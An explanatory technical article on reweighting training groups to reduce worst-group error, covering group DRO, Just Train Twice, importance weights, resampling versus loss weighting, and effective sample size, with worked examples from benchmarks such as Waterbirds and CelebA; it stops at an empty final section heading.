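# Reweighting Groups During Training to Minimise Worst-Group Error: Multiplicative Weights and Importance Weights

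## Worst-group error and the terms of the problem

Group reweighting methods make some parts of the training data count more than others. They address a common weakness of ordinary training, which can produce a machine-learning model that scores well on average but still fails regularly on one identifiable part of the data, such as speakers with a minority accent or photographs with an unusual background. Some methods fix the weight of each part before training begins, while others adjust the weights during training to give more weight to whichever part the model currently handles worst.

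Content moderation is a standard example. In the conference slides for *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts online comments into toxic and non-toxic and gets 92.6% of test comments right. On non-toxic comments that mention Black people, such as "I am a black woman", its accuracy is 69.2%, so it wrongly flags almost one in three. In the paper behind the slides, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to the training data, where mentions of certain demographic groups often go together with toxicity, so a model can use the mention as a shortcut. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds for most training examples but misleads the model on the rest.

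The slides credit the 69.2% to *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmark datasets, but there it is the lowest group accuracy of a classifier trained on equal shares of toxic and non-toxic comments. Under ordinary training, the full paper gives 74.6% for the same kind of comment, and its lowest accuracy is 57.4%, on toxic comments that mention Christians. In a different classifier, examined in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the worst group is non-toxic comments mentioning Black people, at 44.0%, so which group fares worst depends on the model as well as the data.

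### Average loss and group loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written $\theta$, to reduce a loss: a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all $n$ training examples, a procedure with the name empirical risk minimisation (ERM):

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its correct label and $\ell$ the loss. Suppose that every training example also has a group label. A group is a part of the data whose error we measure separately, and it often combines a class with some other attribute, as in "non-toxic, mentions Black people". The class is included because, as *WILDS* explains, two identities could have equal overall accuracy while the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about one and misses abusive comments about the other.

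The group loss $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the examples in group $g$, and the worst-group loss is the largest of these, $\max_g L_g(\theta)$. Worst-group error is the largest share of wrong answers in any group, and worst-group accuracy is one minus that error. People report accuracy, but it changes in jumps as single answers flip from wrong to right, so they use the loss for gradient-based training and hope that accuracy improves with it.

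If group $g$ supplies a fraction $p_g$ of the training draws (its sampling share), then the average loss is $\sum_g p_g L_g(\theta)$. A rare group therefore barely registers. Take two groups with shares of 99% and 1%, and two candidate models:

| | Error on the 99% group | Error on the 1% group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 60% | 1.59% |
| Model B | 2% | 10% | 2.08% |

A has better average error, although it fails on most of the rare group. One point of error on the large group adds as much to the average as 99 points on the small one. A model could get every rare example wrong and still have 99% accuracy overall.

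Minimising the average loss can leave a small group with a much higher loss than a large one. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy problem in which the model is a single number $\theta$, one group sits at $-1$, the other at $+1$, and the loss is the squared distance to $\theta$. If the groups make up 99% and 1% of the data, the average loss is smallest at $\theta = -0.98$, where the large group has a loss of 0.0004 and the small group has a loss of about 3.92. The worst-group loss is smallest at $\theta = 0$, where both groups have a loss of 1, but the average loss rises from about 0.04 to 1. The trade-off is usually less severe in real tasks because one classifier can often serve both groups fairly well, though this is not guaranteed.

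Hashimoto and colleagues call low average loss alongside high loss on a small group "representation disparity", and worried about its effects over time. People who get poor results from a product tend to leave it, so they supply less data for the next round of training and their share $p_g$ shrinks further. In one of their simulations, two groups start with equal size and nearly equal accuracy, but after 500 rounds of retraining on the remaining users, almost no data comes from one of the groups.

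### The worst mixture is the worst group

The alternative to ERM is to minimise the largest group loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

This objective has a second reading. Suppose the data a model meets in use contains the same groups in different proportions, with a fraction $q_g$ from group $g$. The $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The model's expected loss on that mixture is $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average can never exceed its largest term:

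$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

The two sides are equal when all the weight sits on the worst group. So the worst loss over every possible mixture is exactly the worst-group loss, and the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

For model A above, an even mixture gives an error of 30.5%, and a mixture of only the rare group gives 60%, the highest error of any mixture.

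Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built their training method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), on this form. The method is "distributionally robust" because it guards against a set of possible test distributions. Earlier work often took that set to be everything within some distance of the training data. Such a set can include implausible cases, which makes the resulting models too pessimistic. Group DRO uses prior knowledge to restrict the set to mixtures of known groups. This requires a group label on every training example, but the model does not need the label after training.

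Rewriting a maximum over groups as a maximum over group weights $q$ lets a training procedure update the weights gradually alongside the model, whereas the group with the highest loss can change abruptly. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) starts from the same pair of nested problems and adds a privacy guarantee to training.

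The protection covers only changes in the groups' proportions. If the contents of a group change, the argument above no longer applies, because $L_g$ itself changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing which bird species make up a minority group in an image benchmark, and most of the methods it compares lose a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

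### One known mixture or any mixture

Trying to do well on rare groups can mean two different things. When the group proportions in deployment are known but differ from those in training, the right target is the average loss under the known mixture. For example, a hospital may know that a condition makes up 20% of its cases but only 1% of its training records. Importance weights suit this target because they multiply each example's loss by a factor that makes up for its group's rarity in training. When the proportions are unknown or drift, or when the people responsible want a minimum level of performance for every group regardless of size, the target is the worst-group loss. Multiplicative updates suit this target because they raise the weight of groups with high loss as training proceeds.

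If the rare group makes up 20% of cases in use, model A's error is 12.8% and model B's is 3.6%, so knowing the mixture is already enough to pick B. If the rare group stays at 1%, A has the lower average error. The two break even when the group reaches about 2% of use. Someone who is sure that the share will stay below that has no statistical reason to prefer B, though there may be a moral one. Both Hashimoto et al. and Cairney-Leeming et al. connect the worst-group objective to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible.

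Sagawa and colleagues showed that when the loss is convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and some technical conditions hold, there is always a fixed mixture of groups for which the best worst-group model also minimises the ordinary weighted loss. In the toy problem with groups at $-1$ and $+1$, this is the even mixture, since equal weights also lead to $\theta = 0$. But the right mixture depends on the solution, so finding it is as hard as solving the worst-group problem.

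Without convexity, even that can fail. Their counterexample has two data points and a loss curve with several valleys. One model keeps the loss on both points at or below 0.6, but for every choice of fixed weights, some other model minimises the weighted loss and has a loss of 1.0 on one of the points. The counterexample proves only that fixed weights can fail when losses are non-convex, as they are for neural networks. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

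### The four standard benchmarks

Most of those experiments use the same four datasets. In each, an attribute predicts the class in most of the training data. Liu and colleagues reported the ERM accuracies below in 2021, after tuning ERM for worst-group accuracy on held-out data.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Smallest training group | ERM average accuracy | ERM worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
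| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 12,731 (toxic, no identity mentioned; four-group version) | 92.6% | 57.4% |

Sagawa and colleagues made **Waterbirds** by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in training 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The table of these counts in Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, has both the bird labels and the background labels the wrong way round. The validation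 and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute "average accuracy" by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. They also warn that tuning would be noisier in practice, where held-out data is usually as skewed as the training data. Because the smallest group has only 56 training images, a single wrong label affects almost 2% of it. A version of the dataset with corrected labels now exists.

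**CelebA** contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to predict whether the hair is blond. The attribute is gender as the dataset records it. In the training set, about 24% of women and 2% of men are blond, so blond men are the rare group.

**MultiNLI** is a language task in which the model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often used negation to create a contradiction. As a result, 76% of the training pairs whose second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" are contradictions. The three classes, each with and without negation, make six groups. Liu and colleagues found the lowest accuracy, 67.9%, on neutral pairs with negation, a group of 1,992. Accuracy was 80.4% on the smallest group, entailment with negation.

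**CivilComments** is the toxicity task from the opening example. The comments and their crowdsourced annotations come from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), and *WILDS* turned them into a benchmark of about 450,000 comments. The annotations record which of eight identities a comment mentions (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), not who wrote it. Crossing the identities with the two labels gives 16 groups. A comment that mentions several identities belongs to several groups, and many comments belong to none. The smallest group has 520 test comments.

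Group DRO in its usual form needs groups that do not overlap. Liu and colleagues therefore trained it on four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity, but still measured worst-group accuracy on the 16 overlapping groups. Because the training and evaluation groups differ, CivilComments is an awkward test of whether a method achieves its training objective. *WILDS* also cautions that annotators may disagree more often about comments on some identities than on others, so part of the gap between groups could reflect noisy labels, which reweighting would not repair.

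These datasets are still in use. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) evaluates on all four, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses three of them. It lists group DRO at 90.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 69.0% on CivilComments, each within a percentage point of the figure Liu and colleagues listed in 2021. The networks have hardly changed either. *ProME* (2026) still uses ResNet-50 for the images and BERT-base for the comments, both small by current standards.

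The ERM baseline varies much more. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy under ERM was 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues with standard settings, 72.6% for Liu and colleagues and 85.5% for Idrissi and colleagues. On CelebA it was 41.1%, 47.2% and 79.7%. All three teams started from a pretrained ResNet-50. Tuning probably explains much of the spread, since Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings per method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which retrains only a network's last layer, ERM ranges from 20% to 84% across Waterbirds and CelebA. A 15-point gain over ERM on these benchmarks may therefore come entirely from a poorly tuned baseline.

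## Choosing the groups

Worst-group error depends on how the data is divided into groups. If the division misses the model's shortcut, the failure stays hidden and reweighting cannot correct it. Practitioners usually choose an attribute $a$ that they suspect the model uses as a shortcut, where $a$ is correlated with the class label $y$ in the training data but does not determine it. They then make one group for every pair $(a, y)$, which gives $|A| \times |Y|$ groups for an attribute with $|A|$ values and a label with $|Y|$ values.

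### Class label times suspected attribute

In Waterbirds the label is the bird type and the suspected attribute is the background, so the recipe gives four groups. Sagawa and colleagues classed seabirds (such as gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards) as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. Their water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and their land backgrounds are forests.

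To see why the groups need both parts, take a classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water. The training counts give its accuracy under four ways of dividing the data:

| Division | Accuracy of the background-only classifier in each group |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| By bird type | 95.0% on landbirds, 95.0% on waterbirds |
| By background | 98.4% on land, 85.2% on water |
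| By both | 100% on the two matching groups, 0% on the two mismatched groups |

Dividing the birds by type reveals no gap. Dividing them by background reveals a modest gap, but reweighting those two groups would not remove the shortcut, because 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds whatever weight that group has. Dividing by both type and background gives four groups. With a weight of one quarter each, the background no longer helps predict the bird type, and the shortcut's weighted accuracy falls to 50%.

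### Too few groups or too many

Defining groups by every attribute that might matter can make them very small, because each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. Five yes-or-no attributes and a two-way label make 64. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 training images, and one more attribute that split it evenly would leave two groups of 28. Each image would then account for 3.6 points of its group's accuracy, and an accuracy measured on 28 images has a standard error of almost 6 points when the true value is 90%. This noise matters more for a worst-group objective than for an average, because the largest of many noisy losses is often the largest by chance.

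Models also generalise worse on small groups. In one of the group DRO models that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in test than in training for the smallest group and 1.0 point lower for the largest.

They also tested how a poor choice of groups affects worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, where the misleading attribute is gender, they withheld gender from group DRO and supplied "wearing lipstick" instead, along with four distractors (eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face). Together with hair colour, these attributes made 64 groups. The resulting model had a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

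So using the wrong groups lost about 8 points but kept most of the gain. The experiment changed both the attribute and the number of groups, so we can't tell which change caused the loss. The ERM baseline is also weak, because its network had the same strong penalty on large parameters as the group DRO models. Idrissi and colleagues later reached 79.7% with well-tuned ERM, and the 64-group model shows no gain over that result.

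### Partitions that no group weights can repair

Lipstick probably worked as a substitute because it tracks gender closely. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) studied partitions that do not track the misleading attribute. They call a partition "clean" if each group holds a single combination of attribute and label, and "imperfect" if the groups mix combinations such that no weighting of the groups removes the link between attribute and label.

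Their example has a misleading attribute $S$ and a label $Y$, both 0 or 1, and two groups of equal size. In group 1, the label is a coin flip when $S=0$ and always 1 when $S=1$. In group 2, the label is always 0 when $S=0$ and a coin flip when $S=1$. Suppose that $S$ is evenly split in each group, and put weight $q$ on group 1 and $1-q$ on group 2. Then

$$P(Y=0 \mid S=0) = \tfrac{q}{2} + (1-q) = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}, \qquad P(Y=0 \mid S=1) = \tfrac{1-q}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{q}{2}.$$

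The difference between the two is one half for every value of $q$. Extra weight on group 2 adds useful examples with $S=1$ and $Y=0$, but it adds just as much evidence that $S=0$ means $Y=0$.

Zhou and colleagues built the same trap into CelebA. Their first group contains no blond men, so being male settles the answer there, while its women are half blond and half dark-haired. Their second group contains no blond women, and its men are half and half. They trained on such partitions and measured worst-group accuracy on the clean groups, averaging over five runs:

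| Task | ERM | Group DRO, clean groups | Group DRO, imperfect groups | Group-conditional DRO, imperfect groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Toxic tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |

With imperfect groups, group DRO did about as well as ERM. The CelebA and MultiNLI partitions are deliberately unfavourable, so they show how bad results can get, not what is typical. The tweet partition is more natural and more worrying. It groups tweets by the dialect a classifier assigned to them but not by label, which is the same mistake as grouping Waterbirds by background alone. About 60% of the training tweets in African American English are labelled "abusive", compared with 18% of those in White-aligned English, and reweighting whole dialects cannot change either percentage.

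Group-conditional DRO, proposed by Zhou and colleagues, also weights examples inside each group. It sorts a group's examples by loss, multiplies the weights of those with the highest loss by a constant $1/\beta$, and scales down the rest so that the group's total weight stays the same. It upweights a smaller fraction of the examples in larger groups. With the $\beta = 0.1$ used for the imperfect CelebA groups, about 3% of the larger group and 7% of the smaller one get ten times their original weight. That 7% is roughly 3,600 images, enough to include all 1,387 blond men. The group weights change at every training step, but the example weights change only once per pass through the data, or when worst-group accuracy on held-out data drops, because frequent re-sorting is slow and unstable.

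The gain came with lower average accuracy, at 89.3% on CelebA against 95.8% for group DRO on the same imperfect groups, and 72.0% against 79.6% on the tweets. Worst-group accuracy on the tweets also varied by almost 7 points between runs. The method still depended on someone knowing the right groups, because Zhou and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on the clean groups of a validation set.

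### Training data without group labels

Often nobody has labelled the attribute at all, because doing so for hundreds of thousands of examples, as in CivilComments, is expensive.

One substitute is to cluster similar examples and treat each cluster as a group. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tweets into eight clusters by similarity of sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). Group DRO on those clusters had a worst-group accuracy of 32.8%, slightly below ERM, while the group-conditional version reached 45.1%. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) clusters within each class, using embeddings from a frozen pretrained model. Each group then has a single label, which avoids the mistake in the dialect partition, though the clusters may still reflect something other than the misleading attribute.

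A second substitute is the model's own mistakes. Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Train a first model by ERM for $T$ epochs (passes through the data), stopping before it fits every example.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which each example from the error set appears $\lambda$ times and every other example appears once.
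4. Train a new model by ERM on that set.

The early stop matters because a model that fits everything leaves an empty error set. For Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues settled on $T = 60$ and $\lambda = 100$. The error set caught 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but those made up only 19% of it. From the figures they report, the set had about 260 images, and after a hundredfold repetition the shares of the four groups change roughly like this:

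| Group | Original share | Share after repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 13% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 48% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 16% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, for which the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model gets them wrong because waterbirds are rare in the training data. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group barely changed the accuracy (86%). The method therefore seems to work by changing the group proportions.

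Just Train Twice also works better when the error set stays fixed. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the set from the second model's current mistakes, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% with a refresh every 10 epochs, 72.1% with one every 20, and 88.6% with one every 50. Methods that form groups online from the examples that are currently difficult may have the same problem.

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, removed the need to stop the first model early. They train it normally on 80% of the training data and compute weights on the other 20%, where even a fully trained model still makes mistakes. They then retrain only the last layer on that 20%. The weight of example $i$ is

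$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i} \exp(-\gamma\, \hat p_i),$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first model gives to the correct class, $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the size of that class, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly poor predictions count. The table compares worst-group accuracies for the two methods with those of ERM and of group DRO, which uses the true group labels in training:

| Benchmark | ERM | Just Train Twice | Automatic Feature Reweighting | Group DRO |
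|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 68.7% | 69.9% |

Liu and colleagues report that Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average. The share ranges from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. They note that on CivilComments, balancing the two classes also does about as well as group DRO. Just Train Twice and group DRO both need group labels on a validation set for tuning.

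CelebA is the benchmark where both methods remain furthest behind group DRO, and Qiu and colleagues looked into why. On Waterbirds, a setting of $\gamma = 4.4$ brought the four groups' total weights to 23%, 15%, 31% and 31%. On CelebA no value came close to balance. To find out whether their formula was to blame, they trained a small neural network $f$ to produce the weights, giving it only the first model's predicted probabilities and the correct class. Its training loss was the average distance of the four group totals from one quarter:

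$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{g=1}^{4}\left|\sum_{i:\,g_i=g} f(p_i, y_i) - \frac{1}{4}\right|.$$

The totals never reached one quarter. Qiu and colleagues conclude that no function of those two inputs can balance the CelebA groups. That conclusion would also apply to Just Train Twice, since its weights depend on the same information.

Two blond people for whom the first model predicts the same probability get the same weight, whatever their gender. Balance therefore requires some level of predicted probability at which blond men are at least as common as blond women. CelebA's training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. At the ERM accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured on test data (89.1% for blond women and 47.2% for blond men), a model would misclassify about 2,500 of the women and 730 of the men, so women would outnumber men by more than three to one even among the mistakes.

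A failed search does not prove that no solution exists. If every example had a distinct probability, a lookup table could assign any weights, but filling it in would require the group labels that the method is meant to do without. Qiu and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 86% by retraining the last layer with truly balanced weights, so the missing labels lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA by about 4 points. This limit applies only to methods that do nothing beyond reweighting. Correct-N-Contrast also uses the first model's mistakes but changes the second model's loss function, and it reached 88.8% on CelebA without group labels in training.

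### Shifts inside a group

Even perfectly chosen groups do not protect a model when the examples within a group change, as when the waterbirds on land belong to new species. Such shifts are also hard to measure without labels, such as species, that reveal them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports experiments only on images because comparable labels are difficult to obtain for text.

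Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, add a third level to the worst-group problem:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}_g} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right].$$

The set $\mathcal{P}_g$ contains every distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of group $g$'s training data, and the supremum (sup) is the highest expected loss over that set. The Wasserstein distance is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. The model must then do well on the worst mixture of groups even when each group's distribution has shifted to the worst one in its set.

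Searching that set exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so Konti and colleagues replace the distance limit with a penalty. Each round of training first uses gradient ascent to move every training example to a nearby point $z$ that makes $\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c$ as large as possible, where $c$ is the cost of the move and $\gamma$ (unrelated to the $\gamma$ in the previous method) is the size of the penalty. It then averages these values within each group, multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of its average, and updates the model on the reweighted groups. With a very large penalty, the examples stay where they are and the method reduces to group DRO.

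They tested the new method on the Adult dataset, which labels 47,621 people by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. They formed six groups by combining three race categories with the income label. To create a shift within the groups, they trained on data with equal numbers at each education level and tested on the natural distribution. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy averaged 61.3%, against 56.1% for group DRO and 8.2% for ERM. The 5-point lead over group DRO is about the size of the variation between runs (6.1 points for the new method and 3.9 for group DRO), so this experiment alone is modest evidence that the new method is better. In a second experiment, which varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%, the lead was wider, at 60–63% against 40–45%.

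The best penalty was the smallest of the eleven that Konti and colleagues tried. It hardly restrains the examples, so the number and size of the gradient steps probably determine how far the examples move. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 58% at all eleven settings, so the gain does not depend on finding exactly the right penalty, but a single small table of census data is weak evidence about images or text.

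## Computing fixed importance weights

If developers know what the group proportions will be when a model is used, or choose the proportions they want it to serve, they can compute one weight per group before training and keep it fixed. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) gave the standard statistical form of this method, which weights each term of the log-likelihood by the input's density in the target population divided by its density in the sample.

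### From a density ratio to a group weight

Let $z$ stand for an example (an input with its label), with probability $p_{\text{tr}}(z)$ in the training distribution and $p_{\text{te}}(z)$ in the target distribution. The goal is a low average loss under the target, but all the data comes from training. Multiplying and dividing by the training probability connects the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{te}}[\ell(\theta; z)] = \sum_z p_{\text{te}}(z)\,\ell(\theta; z) = \sum_z p_{\text{tr}}(z)\,\frac{p_{\text{te}}(z)}{p_{\text{tr}}(z)}\,\ell(\theta; z) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tr}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{te}}(z)}{p_{\text{tr}}(z)}\,\ell(\theta; z)\right].$$

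An example's importance weight is the ratio of its probability under the target distribution to its probability under the training distribution. Every kind of example that occurs in the target must also have some chance of occurring in training, because no weight can make up for examples that never appear.

In general the ratio is hard to find, because it requires both distributions. It becomes simple if only the proportions of the groups change and the contents of each group stay the same. The probability of an example is then its group's share times its probability within the group. The second factor is the same in training and in use, so it cancels. With $t_g$ for the group's share of the target and $p_g$ for its sampling share, the weight is

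$$w_g = \frac{t_g}{p_g}.$$

The weighted training loss is $\sum_g p_g w_g L_g = \sum_g t_g L_g$, which is the average loss under the target mixture. In the hospital example, the condition makes up 1% of the records and 20% of the cases in use, so each record with the condition gets a weight of 20 and every other record gets 0.81.

Waterbirds has no natural deployment mixture, so the practitioner has to choose one. The usual choice gives each of the four groups an equal share, so a group with $n_g$ training images gets a weight of $4{,}795/(4 n_g)$. An alternative keeps the training proportions of landbirds and waterbirds (77% and 23%) but splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds.

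| Group | Images | Weight for equal shares | Weight for evenly split backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.51 | 10.0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 | 9.9 |

Under either target, the background does not help predict the type of bird. But the smallest group's weight is more than twice as large with equal shares, because that target also corrects for waterbirds being rarer than landbirds. In both columns the weights average one over the 4,795 images, so weighting does not change the overall scale of the loss.

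### Weighting, resampling and discarding

There are three common ways to apply these weights.

Loss weighting draws training images uniformly and multiplies each image's loss by $w_g$. With equal group shares on Waterbirds, a mistake on a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as the same mistake on a landbird on land.

Resampling changes which images the model sees instead of weighting their losses. Each draw picks a group with probability $t_g$ and then a random image from that group. Sagawa and colleagues applied their fixed weights this way. Over 4,795 draws, an image's weight is the average number of times it appears, which is 21.4 for a waterbird on land and 0.34 for a landbird on land.

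Discarding means training on a random subset of the data that has the target proportions. On Waterbirds, this keeps all 56 images in the smallest group and 56 from each of the others, for a total of 224 images, or 4.7% of the data. For a general target, the fraction of each group to keep is the group's weight divided by the largest weight.

Loss weighting and resampling have the same expected gradient. With loss weighting, an example from group $g$ is drawn with probability $p_g$ and its gradient is multiplied by $w_g$, so the group contributes $p_g w_g \nabla L_g = t_g \nabla L_g$. With resampling, the example is drawn with probability $t_g$ and its gradient is left unweighted, so the contribution is the same. Discarding examples gives this gradient only on average over all the subsets that could have been drawn. A single training run uses one subset, and its 56 landbirds on land may not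 represent the original 3,498 well. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) reduces this problem by retraining the last layer on several balanced subsets and averaging the results.

### How the gradient noise differs

Weighting the loss and sampling groups equally give the same expected gradient, but training is not equally stable under the two. When batches of 32 images are drawn uniformly from Waterbirds, 69% contain no waterbird on land, and when one appears, its loss is multiplied by 21.4. A batch drawn with equal group probabilities contains eight such images on average, each with a weight of one.

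An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, worked out the difference for two groups, assuming that all examples in a group have the same loss. For a model with a single parameter, their variances for one random draw extend to any number of groups as

$$\text{resampling: } \sum_g t_g (L_g')^2 - \Big(\sum_g t_g L_g'\Big)^2, \qquad \text{loss weighting: } \sum_g t_g w_g (L_g')^2 - \Big(\sum_g t_g L_g'\Big)^2,$$

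where $L_g'$ is the slope of the group's loss. The only difference is the extra factor $w_g$ in the first term. If the four Waterbirds groups had slopes of the same size, that term would be 7.35 times as large under loss weighting, since 7.35 is the average of the four weights.

They also built an example in which this noise leads to the wrong answer. The loss of group 1 has its minimum at $\theta = -1$ and is flat for positive $\theta$. The loss of group 2 has its minimum at $\theta = 1$ and is flat for negative $\theta$. The target shares of groups 1 and 2 are 40% and 60%, so $\theta = 1$ is the better solution, but their sampling shares are 90% and 10%, which gives weights of 0.44 and 6.

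Suppose training starts at $\theta = 1.1$ with a learning rate of 0.5. Draws from group 1 have no effect there. Each draw from group 2 moves $\theta$ by $0.5 \times 6 = 3$ times its distance from 1, so $\theta$ ends up twice as far away on the other side. The successive positions are 1.1, 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. The fifth such draw puts $\theta$ in the wrong valley, where the small weight of 0.44 keeps it. Under resampling, each draw from group 2 would halve the distance to 1.

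The stability condition that An and colleagues derive for this example simplifies to a maximum learning rate of 2 for resampling and $2/w_g$ for loss weighting. Around $\theta = 1$, the limit for loss weighting is one third, below the 0.5 used here. A smaller learning rate does not always help. In a related example, loss weighting drifted into the wrong valley even at a learning rate of 0.12, while resampling stayed in the right one.

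These toy problems have one parameter, and every example in a group is identical, so they don't show the harm that repeating examples can do. In a real dataset, a large network can memorise the 56 images it sees 21 times per epoch, and its worst-group accuracy can then collapse as training continues. Resampling makes the steps steadier but adds no information about the rare group.

### Effective sample size

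The information that is left after weighting has a standard measure, the effective sample size. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) credits it to Kish (1965):

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size estimates how many unweighted draws from the target would give an equally precise average. It equals the number of examples $n$ if all the weights are equal, and it is close to 1 if one example has nearly all the weight. When the weights average one, it can be written as $n/(1 + \text{Var}[w])$, a form that *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) attributes to Kong and colleagues.

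With group weights, the formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}} = \sum_g \frac{t_g^2}{n_g}.$$

For Waterbirds with equal shares, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 652, less than 14% of the 4,795 images. The average loss over the target mixture is about as uncertain as it would be with 652 images drawn from that mixture. Resampling doesn't raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ above 652, however many draws it makes, because it repeats the same images. With evenly split backgrounds, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 912. Discarding images to balance the groups leaves only 224.

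Most of the sum comes from the smallest group. With equal shares, the effective sample size cannot exceed $16 \times 56 = 896$, however many images the other groups have. Adding 56 waterbirds on land would raise it from 652 to 1,026, while doubling the number of landbirds on land would raise it only to 656.

The formula is a rule of thumb that uses only the weights and ignores the quantity being averaged. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* calls it a useful general measure, but *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that its derivation needs so many assumptions that the formula is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation.

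If $s_g$ is the standard deviation of the loss within group $g$, the variance of the weighted average loss is $\sum_g t_g^2 s_g^2/n_g$. The formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ assumes that every $s_g$ is the same. If the standard deviation for waterbirds on land were twice that of the other groups, the true variance would be 3.2 times as large, but $n_{\text{eff}}$ would still be 652. The loss often varies most in rare groups, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is more likely to be too high than too low.

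### Weights and data collection

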